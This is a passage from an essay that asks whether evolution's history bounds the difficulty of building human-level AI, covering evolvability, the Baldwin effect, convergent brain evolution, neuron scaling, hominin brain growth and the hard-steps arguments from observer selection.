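A learner that sees individual examples can learn parity easily. With 100 signals, it needs only slightly more than 100 random examples, because each example gives it an equation and it can solve the equations together. Evolution can't efficiently build a parity function into an animal, but it might produce an animal that works one out from experience. Valiant's limit therefore applies to innate abilities, and we can infer much less from it about what an evolved learner can do.

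The learner still has to evolve. Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolve in stages, each of which happens to make the next target reachable by selection. This is a conjecture about biology, and the theorems don't show that such stages led to brains.

### Drawing on past environments

Evolution might also get better at searching over time. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that selection changes how development turns mutations into traits, and that these changes can store information about past environments. Suppose birds have repeatedly done well with beaks that were either long and narrow or short and wide. Selection then favours links between the genes for length and width that make these combinations more likely, so later mutations will tend to produce one of the two shapes. Some neural networks learn in much the same way, by strengthening connections between units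 that are active together.

If development only stored old solutions, it would be of little use in a new environment. In 2017 Kouvaris and colleagues, Watson among them, simulated networks of genes that evolved in a changing environment. The favoured phenotypes belonged to a larger family with a shared structure. Some populations evolved to produce only the phenotypes that selection had favoured before, like a learner that memorises its examples. Others could also produce new members of the family. Populations were more likely to gain this ability when the environment was noisy or when each connection between genes carried a fitness penalty. Programmers use similar measures to stop neural networks from memorising.

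*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) builds a broader argument on a more recent finding about neural networks. A network's performance on new cases gets worse as its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) approaches the number needed to fit the training data exactly, but improves again when the number goes far beyond that. Researchers call this double descent. Older theory did not predict the second improvement, because it held that a network with too few parameters misses the pattern in its training data and one with too many memorises the noise. One explanation for the improvement is that a very large network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find the smooth, simple ones.

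Frank treats the connections that regulate genes as parameters, past environments as training data and selection as the training method. On this view, organisms with more complex gene regulation should have more general solutions to problems, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. Old regulatory circuits should also cope with a wider range of conditions than recently evolved ones.

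Double descent is well documented in neural networks, but Frank presents no new biological data, and the comparison with organisms remains a prediction. It depends on selection favouring simple solutions in a similar way to the methods used to train networks. Frank also expects extra connections to help, whereas the populations in Kouvaris's simulations generalised better when connections carried a fitness penalty. Both could be right, since a large network can still settle on a simple solution, but the simulations don't directly support the claim that size itself is what matters.

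If Frank is right, evolution searched more effectively as organisms became more complex, and animals with brains had the greatest advantage. This doesn't necessarily put engineers behind, because they already have the large networks that Frank's argument draws on.

### Does selection favour evolvability?

Biologists disagree about whether selection favours the capacity to produce useful variation for its own sake. The argument that it does starts with environments that keep returning to the same few conditions. Suppose each condition lasts 10,000 generations and a lineage is 1% less fit until it readapts. If one lineage takes 100 generations to readapt and another takes 1,100, the faster one has an average fitness advantage of 0.1%. Selection can act on a difference that small in a population of more than a few thousand.

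Sceptics reply that selection can't favour a gene for improving mutations that haven't occurred yet. The gene can benefit from this effect only after such a mutation occurs in the same genome, and in a sexual species recombination usually separates the two within a few generations. The mutation then spreads without the gene that made it possible. This objection is weaker for asexual organisms, or for a gene located next to the ones it influences.

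Evolvability can also arise as a by-product. A duplicated gene may spread because it is harmless, or because the organism benefits from more of the gene's product, and later mutations can give the spare copy a new function. Neutral networks help populations find new phenotypes, but they exist because of how molecules fold. The by-product explanation seems safer than direct selection for evolvability, at least in sexual animals, because it doesn't require selection to act on future benefits. For the upper-limit argument, how this organisation arose matters less than how hard it would be to replace.

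### Twenty genes and one good combination

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could influence the direction of evolution, even though animals don't pass on what they learn. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour is more likely to survive, and over many generations selection may favour genes that make the behaviour easier to learn or partly innate. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

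In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of how learning can guide evolution. Each animal has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations is useful. The rest are equally useless, so the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike. If genes fixed every connection, selection would have no slope to climb, and finding the useful combination would take about a million animals on average.

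Hinton and Nowlan allowed each of the 20 genes to take one of three forms. Two of them fix the connection as present or absent, and the third leaves it open to learning. Each of the 1,000 animals in the first generation had about half its connections open and a quarter fixed each way. An animal could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections during its life, and it stopped if it found the good combination. Its chance of being chosen as a parent was proportional to

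1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of trials it had left. An animal that never succeeded scored 1, and one born with the right connections scored 20.

An animal with even one connection fixed wrongly can never succeed. The chance of having no wrong connections is (3/4)^20, or about 1 in 315, so roughly three animals in the first generation could in principle learn the answer. The average fitness of such an animal depends on how many connections it has to learn.

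| Connections left to learning | Average fitness if the rest are correct |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning creates a slope around the spike in fitness. An animal with ten connections left to learn leaves many more offspring than one with fifteen, although neither is born with the good combination. Wrongly fixed connections disappeared within a few dozen generations, but many connections stayed open to learning. As the table shows, fixing the last five raises fitness by only about 3%, so selection for fixing them is weak. Learning therefore slowed evolution near the peak, although it sped it up farther away.

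The model doesn't show that learning reduces the number of combinations that have to be tested. A thousand animals with a thousand trials each make a million trials per generation, about as many as blind guessing needs. The first generation has only about a 43% chance of containing an animal that succeeds, compared with about 60% for a million independent guesses, because a learner may try the same combination twice. Learning helps animals because a trial takes much less time and energy than producing another animal. A programmer simulating them still has to compute every trial, and saves computation only afterwards, when selection can follow the slope.

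The slope also depends on three assumptions that made the search easier: the animals recognised the good combination as soon as they found it, the combination stayed the same from one generation to the next, and genes could have directly fixed what an animal learned. Much of what people learn, such as a language, fails to meet at least the last two. Selection can then favour better learning, but it cannot make the particular content innate.

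### A compact genome and a large brain

The human genome is too small to hold a complete wiring diagram of the brain. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 10^14 connections between them. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so listing where each connection leads would take about 3.6 × 10^15 bits, which is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity of 6 × 10^9 bits. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections in response to experience.

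This gives some support to the upper-limit argument. Evolution had to find the rules, but most of what an educated adult knows came from other people and the surrounding world. Engineers can supply that knowledge as data, so they only have to find the learner. A learner is also useful in many environments, so selection could keep improving it as conditions changed.

But much of an animal's ability doesn't come from learning. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour depends on innate wiring, and that this wiring has to be encoded as general rules because the genome's capacity is limited. On this view, experience completes a brain that already contains a lot of information about the world. An engineer who started with an unstructured learner would have to make up for the missing wiring with more data, or search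 for an equivalent.

Evolution also had to find more than the genome's small size suggests. The monkey's 21-character program is short only because the computer can already carry out a "print" instruction. A genome likewise depends on cells that can read it and on a long-established system of development. The few megabytes that distinguish one brain design from another might be far harder to find in a different encoding.

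Engineers may not need the same encoding if their own methods provide similar advantages. Johnston and colleagues cite work showing that neural networks with random parameters tend to produce simple outputs, and that training finds those outputs about as often as random parameters produce them. So neural networks seem to share at least one useful bias of the genotype-phenotype map. Nobody knows whether they also have a counterpart to the innate structure that Zador describes.

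Evolving a learner could take far more computation than training one. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Engineers who already had a learner as good as a newborn's brain, and ran it as efficiently, could train it to adulthood with about that much computation. Cotra estimates that the evolutionary search that produced such a learner took 10^17 times as much.

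## Was the path to complex cognition gradual?

A learner as capable as a human newborn evolved only once, but animals on several other branches learn flexibly and use tools. Nobody has measured a fitness landscape for cognition, so we infer its shape from the animals that evolved. Clever animals outside the human line indicate how often lineages evolved part of the way toward human cognition. The brains, fossils and genes of humans and their relatives provide some evidence about whether the last part involved a jump.

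### Clever animals on other branches

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and its other descendants include earthworms. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal visually and use tools. Crows and ravens split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive other birds to protect hidden food. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that eight young ravens performed much like chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests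 adapted from one for apes.

Readers of Kosoy's post counted clever crows and octopuses as evidence against a lucky search, because humans could have evolved without them. That evidence could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 animal lineages each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming that clever. The chance that three or more would do so is only about 1 in 6,600. If each had a 1-in-10 chance, at least three successes would be almost certain. This calculation treats the lineages as independent, although they share an ancestor.

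### Two ways to build a forebrain

Birds and mammals offer the best test of independence because biologists can compare their brains cell by cell. In mammals, reasoning depends heavily on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and most of the corresponding region, the pallium, consists of clusters of neurons, many of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge.

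*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) recounts the long dispute over these structures. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in the bird's ridge resemble those in the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, which suggested that they had evolved separately. The two camps continued to study different evidence, either adult circuits or embryos.

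Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) tracked when and where neurons form in chicks, geckos and mice. The finished sensory circuits were much alike, but their neurons formed at different times and in different regions of the embryo. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), a co-author compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

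In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from lizards and mice. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of other neurons, had clear counterparts in all three. So did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged a good deal. Some neurons that began in separate regions of the chick embryo also became more alike as they matured, so where a neuron starts doesn't fully determine what it becomes.

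The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), found more signs of a shared inheritance. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. By this measure, neurons in one part of the bird pallium closely resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. Experts still disagree about the old argument between Puelles and Karten. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Karten's former colleague Onur Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten better.

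Two lineages reached similar circuits by different developmental routes. This is the important result for the upper-limit argument, because we wouldn't expect to find two such circuits if only one rare sequence of changes could produce them. But these are sensory circuits, and geckos have them too, so having one isn't enough to make an animal as clever as a raven. Both lineages also started with the same inhibitory neurons and some of the same genetic switches, and Tosches thinks there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. A bias that both groups inherited, like the developmental biases in the previous section, may therefore have led them to similar circuits.

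### More neurons of the same kind

Birds with small brains can match apes in cognition partly because their neurons are densely packed. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium.

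These counts use a method from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Researchers break brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples and work out the total. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) uses such counts to argue that brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons across different groups of mammals. A capuchin monkey, for instance, is far more versatile than a capybara, though its brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's weighs 75.

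Rodent and primate brains scale differently with the number of neurons. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, because the neurons are larger too. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times larger. With a thousand times as many neurons, a brain would be about 43,000 times larger under the rodent rule and a little over 1,000 times larger under the primate rule.

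Humans have 86 billion neurons, roughly what the primate rule predicts for a brain of that size. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, which makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 251 billion were in the cerebellum, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

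*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds the human brain 238% larger than expected for a primate of our body mass and ancestry, or about 3.4 times the expected size. This result and the primate rule can both be right, because the result compares brains with bodies, while the rule compares neurons with brains. Herculano-Houzel also disputes the comparison with bodies. Measured against smaller primates, the human brain is within 10% of the expected size, and gorillas and orangutans look like the exceptions because their bodies are so large.

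If human brains are enlarged primate brains, the last part of the search may have been short. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1,500, so by the primate scaling rule humans have nearly four times as many neurons. Two more rounds of division among the cells that produce neurons would quadruple the number. This fits Worden's conclusion that human brains contain little new design. However, counting neurons can't detect changes in how they connect, and a small change in wiring could have been the difficult part.

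### A fourfold increase in seven million years

Fossil skulls preserve the volume of the brain. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts brain volume at about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins (species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees). The average in *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 millilitres in the late Stone Age and has since fallen somewhat.

Researchers dispute whether the growth was steady. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls and separated change within each species from differences between species. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships. They found that relative brain size increased gradually within species, and faster in later ones. The number of times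 a lineage had split into new species did not predict relative brain size, which counts against the idea that brains grew in short bursts as new species formed.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a less regular pattern, with long periods in which brain size hardly changed. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and found two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change between them or in the million years before the first. But even the shorter phase lasted half a million years, or 25,000 generations of 20 years. None of these accounts includes a sudden leap in brain size, though brains might have become much more capable without a change in volume.

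### Genes that make more neurons

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and most of these differences probably do nothing noticeable. Some of the best candidates for a role in brain growth are duplicated genes that only humans have. One, ARHGAP11B, arose when part of an older gene was copied after the split from chimpanzees, and a later change of one letter gave its protein a new ending. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in 2015 that adding this gene to mouse embryos increased the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. In a later experiment, it gave marmoset monkeys a larger and more folded cortex. Another group of duplicates, NOTCH2NL, seems to keep these neuron-producing cells dividing for longer, and another duplicate, SRGAP2C, makes connections between neurons mature more slowly.

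*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of one protein segment drove the evolution of larger brains across monkeys, apes and humans. This is still a hypothesis, and much of the evidence for it is correlational.

These genes are some evidence for a gradual path. Duplication keeps supplying altered copies of genes that already work, and the experiments suggest that one new gene can noticeably change how many neurons a brain produces. Selection could have favoured such a change straight away if the animal could supply the extra neurons with energy. But nobody knows all the changes that made human brains, what order they came in, or whether each one raised fitness when it arose.

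### The case for a leap

The best-known argument for a sudden change comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In 2002 Chomsky, Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion might be the only part of the language faculty unique to humans. Recursion means applying an operation to its own results. A speaker can join "the" and "crow" into a phrase, put that phrase inside "the crow that stole the food", and put that inside a longer sentence, without limit. In a later book, Robert Berwick and Chomsky argued that this operation could not have evolved by degrees, because a mind either can apply it to its own results or can't. They thought it probably began with a small genetic change in one individual.

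This kind of leap need not be hard for evolution. If one mutation produced recursion and recursion was useful, evolution could take that step by ordinary hill-climbing. The leap would be hard only if the mutation was extremely rare, or if many changes had to occur together before any of them helped, as with the hard module in Kosoy's model. Bart de Boer and colleagues calculated in 2020 that language is less likely to have come from a single mutation with a very large benefit than from several mutations with smaller benefits. A large benefit helps a mutation spread, but not enough to make up for how rare such mutations are.

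Recursion also may not be all or nothing in practice. People have trouble following more than two or three clauses nested inside one another, so a mind that could manage one level might gain something from managing two. The human version of FOXP2, the gene most often linked to speech, produces a protein that differs from the chimpanzee's at two places. Neanderthals had both changes, so the changes are poor candidates for a leap in our species alone. *A Brain for Speech* argues for continuity in how monkeys, apes and humans process vocal sounds. None of this explains how grammar evolved, and no other living animal has an intermediate form of it that researchers could study.

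The other main candidate is cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes got about half that. So young children are already much better than chimpanzees at learning from others at an age when they are no better at physical problems.

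A small improvement in social learning can have very large effects. Suppose that each generation invents ten useful techniques and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The number of techniques then settles at

10/(1 − f).

Suppose a group invents 10 techniques each generation. If half of all its techniques survive from one generation to the next, the group's total levels off at 20. At 90% survival it levels off at 100, and at 99% it levels off at 1,000. The groups' brains may differ only slightly, but a visitor who saw only the results would conclude that one group was in a different class. Technology has gone from stone tools to computers in a period when human brains did not grow, so a good part of the gap between apes and engineers did not have to come from natural selection.

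In this model, the same improvement also adds more techniques as learning gets better. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds five techniques, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds fifty. Püschel and colleagues think such feedback, between brains and culture, technology or language, could explain why brain growth accelerated. Feedback makes the end of a climb steeper, so an apparent leap may have been an uphill path that selection followed faster and faster. This possibility removes one reason to believe there was a gap, but it doesn't show that there was none.

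### When being cleverer doesn't pay

Even if small changes could keep improving cognition, selection would favor them only if they also raised fitness, and a cleverer animal isn't always a fitter one. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that energy use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, so a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. An adult who uses 2,500 kilocalories a day spends about 500 on the brain, or 6 for every billion neurons.

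An invented example shows the effect on the landscape. Suppose that an ape with n billion neurons finds an extra 60√n kilocalories of food a day by being clever, and that its brain uses 6n kilocalories a day. More neurons always bring in more food, but each additional billion adds less than the one before. In a richer habitat, where the same ape finds twice as much extra food by being clever, the gain is 120√n.

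| Neurons (billions) | Net gain, ordinary habitat (kcal per day) | Net gain, richer habitat (kcal per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 319 |
| 25 | 150 | 450 |
| 50 | 124 | 549 |
| 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 150 | −165 | 570 |

In the ordinary habitat, selection enlarges the brain until it has 25 billion neurons. The population is then on a fitness peak, although each added neuron would still increase ability. When the value of cleverness doubles, the peak moves to 100 billion neurons and selection enlarges the brain again, with no fitness valley to cross. An observer who recorded only brain size would see a long period without change and then rapid growth, and might wrongly conclude that evolution had spent the first period searching for a better brain.

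Something like this may have held back the other apes. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that limits on energy curb the number of neurons in great apes and that human ancestors overcame those limits. Herculano-Houzel has proposed that they did so by cooking, which gets more energy out of the same food. Other researchers look for reasons intelligence could have become more valuable, such as more difficult foraging or life in complicated social groups.

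The fossil record offers a rough check on whether a lack of variation limited brain growth. Gingerich estimates that average brain volume typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as biologists measure for traits in living populations. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average, so this is a change of about 1.5% per generation. If every step had been an inherited increase, brains would have grown from 350 to 1,499 millilitres in about 100 generations, rather than the roughly 350,000 they took. Most of the steps must have cancelled out, and some were probably not inherited, but size could evidently change far faster than it did over the long run. This suggests that selection for larger brains was weak or inconsistent. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of circuit, for which the right mutations may have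 been scarce.

Supporters of the upper limit expect engineers to avoid evolution's inefficiencies, including its weak selection for intelligence. If greater intelligence gave most animals no net advantage in most periods, much of the computation in Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP took place in lineages that selection was not pushing towards intelligence. But engineers who rewarded only ability would also lose any help that evolution got from traits that spread for other reasons and later proved useful for thinking.

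### Which part of the climb has been repeated

The evidence from convergent evolution covers the range from simple nervous systems to about the intelligence of a crow, an octopus or an ape. Shulman and Bostrom conclude, with several qualifications, that it counts against extreme difficulty within that range.

Convergent minds may not scale. An octopus or a crow may use methods that work well for its own problems but can't develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any human without being any closer to writing a novel. The rodent rule for brain growth is a physical example of a design that scales badly, since a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would be impractically large. Insectivores such as moles follow a rule much like the primate one for the brain as a whole, but not for the cortex. Compact growth of the cortex may therefore have helped set primates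 apart, although densely packed bird brains suggest that there is more than one way to fit many neurons into a small space.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a worse possibility in a footnote. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but with few early designs that can scale. Whichever design came first would fill the available niches and prevent a better one from getting started. Most planets would then have clever animals but no civilisation, and their fossil records up to that level of intelligence might look much like Earth's.

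Separate lineages may also have evolved complex brains because they inherited a lucky trait from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, the worm from which octopuses and humans descend may have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible. Nervous systems themselves appear to have evolved only once, though some biologists argue that comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved theirs separately. The 2025 studies don't rule out an inherited trait of this kind, since birds and mammals share inhibitory neurons and some genetic switches. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence* lists three readings of the evidence, which convergence alone can't decide between: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve,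 it is a hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the common ancestor had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

No lineage outside the human family has gone from ape-like to human-like cognition. This would be strong evidence that the step is hard if later species had a fair chance to make it, but the first technological species may prevent others from emerging. Humans occupy the niche that another toolmaker would need and have caused many extinctions, possibly including those of their closest relatives. If another species had got there first, it would likewise be the one asking this question now. We should therefore expect to find no equals whether the step is easy or hard. How much we can infer about its difficulty from its timing is a separate question.

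The closest thing to a repetition is the increase in brain size that Püschel and colleagues found within one hominin species after another, which was fastest in Neanderthals. Neanderthals evolved brains as large as ours on a separate branch, but they and modern humans both inherited already large brains from a common ancestor that lived less than a million years ago. Their example makes it less likely that the last increase in size needed a rare accident, but we can't tell from it whether one had already happened between the apes and that ancestor.

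## What luck and observer selection can hide

Because of the observation selection effect, we can't tell from our existence alone whether intelligence evolves easily. Suppose a billion planets have life, and either one in ten of them produces a civilisation (the easy hypothesis) or one in a million does (the hard hypothesis). Even on the hard hypothesis, about a thousand civilisations would arise, and each would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. We are in the same position, because we ask about Earth only because evolution succeeded here. If an astronomer had instead picked a planet in advance and a civilisation had then appeared on it, the odds would shift by a factor of 100,000 towards the easy hypothesis.

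### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what to do next. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. We therefore multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it puts in our situation.

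| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a planet with life produces a civilisation | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations on a billion planets | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that find evolution succeeded | 100% | 100% |
| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-sampling alone | 50% | 50% |
| Probability with self-indication added | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Under self-sampling, evolution's success favors neither hypothesis, because a random observer is certain to find that evolution succeeded whether intelligence is easy or hard to produce. This holds only if there are enough planets for some observers to exist under the hard hypothesis. If the chance of success were one in 10^1000 per planet, a billion planets would almost certainly produce no observers, so our existence would be evidence against the hard hypothesis even under self-sampling. Such extreme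 difficulty remains plausible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

The result also depends on the reference class. If the class included every animal, a random member would be far more likely to belong to a civilisation if intelligence is easy to produce than if it is hard, so our being human would be evidence that it is easy. Self-sampling gives no agreed way to choose the class.

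Observer selection still lets us learn from traits that observers can do without. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, the ability of bats to find their way by sound. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second possibility relative to the first by 100. Clever animals outside our own lineage are useful evidence for the same reason.

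### Why self-indication seems too cheap

Self-indication gives the upper-limit argument nearly all the support it needs. It multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10^1000 if the alternative is that it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not hard.

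However, self-indication seems to favour intelligence being moderately hard to evolve rather than as easy as possible. At this difficulty, evolution typically takes billions of years and often succeeds. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If it were common, other civilisations might have settled Earth before humans evolved. Self-indication is also compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than one success per planetary system, as long as civilisations eventually spread to most of the places where observers could live.

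Critics object that nobody should become this confident about biology without examining any biological evidence. The rule also leads to the odd conclusion that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that someone who accepts the rule could hardly reject a theory on which every planet has an immense number of copies on "other planes", since the number of copies would outweigh any initial implausibility.

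Defenders can accept these conclusions, and self-sampling has its own unsolved problem with reference classes. But an argument about fitness landscapes that works equally well whatever their shape is a poor basis for estimating how difficult a search would be. An estimate based on evidence has to draw on Earth's history, especially the dates of its events.

### Carter's coincidence

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took about as long to evolve as the total time Earth will be habitable. Shulman and Bostrom use estimates of about 4 billion years for evolution and about 5.5 billion for the habitable period, which will end because the Sun is slowly growing brighter. Mutation and selection have no obvious connection with the ageing of stars, so we wouldn't expect the two periods to match.

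Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if planets stayed habitable indefinitely. If the average were far shorter than the actual habitable period, we should have appeared much earlier. An average close to the habitable period would be a coincidence. If the average were far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. On the few planets where it did evolve, it would have to do so within the habitable period, and often late in it. Carter therefore concluded that the average is far longer and that intelligent life is rare.

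To explain why, he proposed that the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, each "against the odds within the allowed time" (*Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, 2007).

### Why hard steps look alike

Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in a fixed order, and that step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per billion years once the previous step is complete. Because each step is unlikely, its chance of happening within t billion years is close to λᵢ × t. Ignoring the order, the chance that all n happen is the product of these chances. Only one of the n! possible orders is right, so the chance of completing the sequence by time t is

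P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!

The chance of success grows as tⁿ because the other factors don't change with time. If three steps each take 100 billion years on average, a planet that is habitable for 5.5 billion years has about a 1-in-36,000 chance of completing all three. Doubling the habitable period makes success eight times as likely.

The same reasoning gives the dates. On planets where every step happens in time, the steps are spread as if someone had dropped n points at random along the habitable period. On average, the points divide it into n + 1 equal parts, so step m comes at

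m × (habitable period)/(n + 1).

On planets lucky enough to complete a step in time, a step that takes a trillion years on average will look just like one that takes ten billion, because the steps' rates, the λs, have dropped out of the formula.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, while the other three take roughly a quarter of an hour each. We could tell from these times which locks were easy, but not which of the other three was hardest. Replacing one of those three with a lock that takes a million years on average would make success far rarer without noticeably changing the times.

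For the same reason, an early origin of life is weak evidence that life is common. *A Lonely Universe*, published in *Inference*, infers from how quickly life began on Earth that it should be common. But if four hard steps had to fit into 5.2 billion years, the first would come within 400 million years on about 27% of the planets where all four happened in time.

### A few lucky steps, but not hundreds

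The dates do limit the number of hard steps. Since the chance of finishing by time t grows as tⁿ, the share of successful planets that finish by then is

(t/habitable period)ⁿ.

Hanson assumed that Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left. If the whole habitable period is 5.5 billion years, intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80% of the way through. If intelligence takes seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produce it within such a period would do so at least as early as Earth did. Earth would be somewhat early, but not remarkably so.

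| Hard steps | Average time left over (billion years) | Successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

If intelligence required a hundred hard steps, then on planets where it evolved at all, it would nearly always appear very near the end of the planet's habitable life. Earth has a billion habitable years left. Luck could therefore have helped our ancestors past a few hard steps, but it couldn't have sped up evolution at hundreds of points. Between the hard steps, ordinary evolution must have been capable of the progress we see in the fossil record.

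The limit applies to the number of steps, not their difficulty. Even if seven steps each had a one in 10^100 chance of occurring, the dates would look the same. The limit does give engineers a shorter list of places where extreme difficulty could lie.

Recent history probably includes even fewer hard steps. If humans appeared at the last of seven hard steps, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened since the split. Kosoy's model has a single lucky module, so it is just within that limit. We should expect 0.8 of the other six steps to fall in the 600 million years since the first nervous systems, where Cotra's count begins. If evolution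 was lucky, most of that luck probably came before there were neurons.

### From dates to rarity

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and asked what the dates of those steps imply about how long each takes on average. Their main case has four steps: the origin of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and intelligence.

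They started by assuming that each average could be anything from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10^19 years, with every factor of ten in between equally likely. They then calculated how well each combination of averages predicts the dates in the fossil record, counting only planets where all four steps happened in time. Without this correction for observer selection, the method would almost guarantee that every step happens within 100 billion years.

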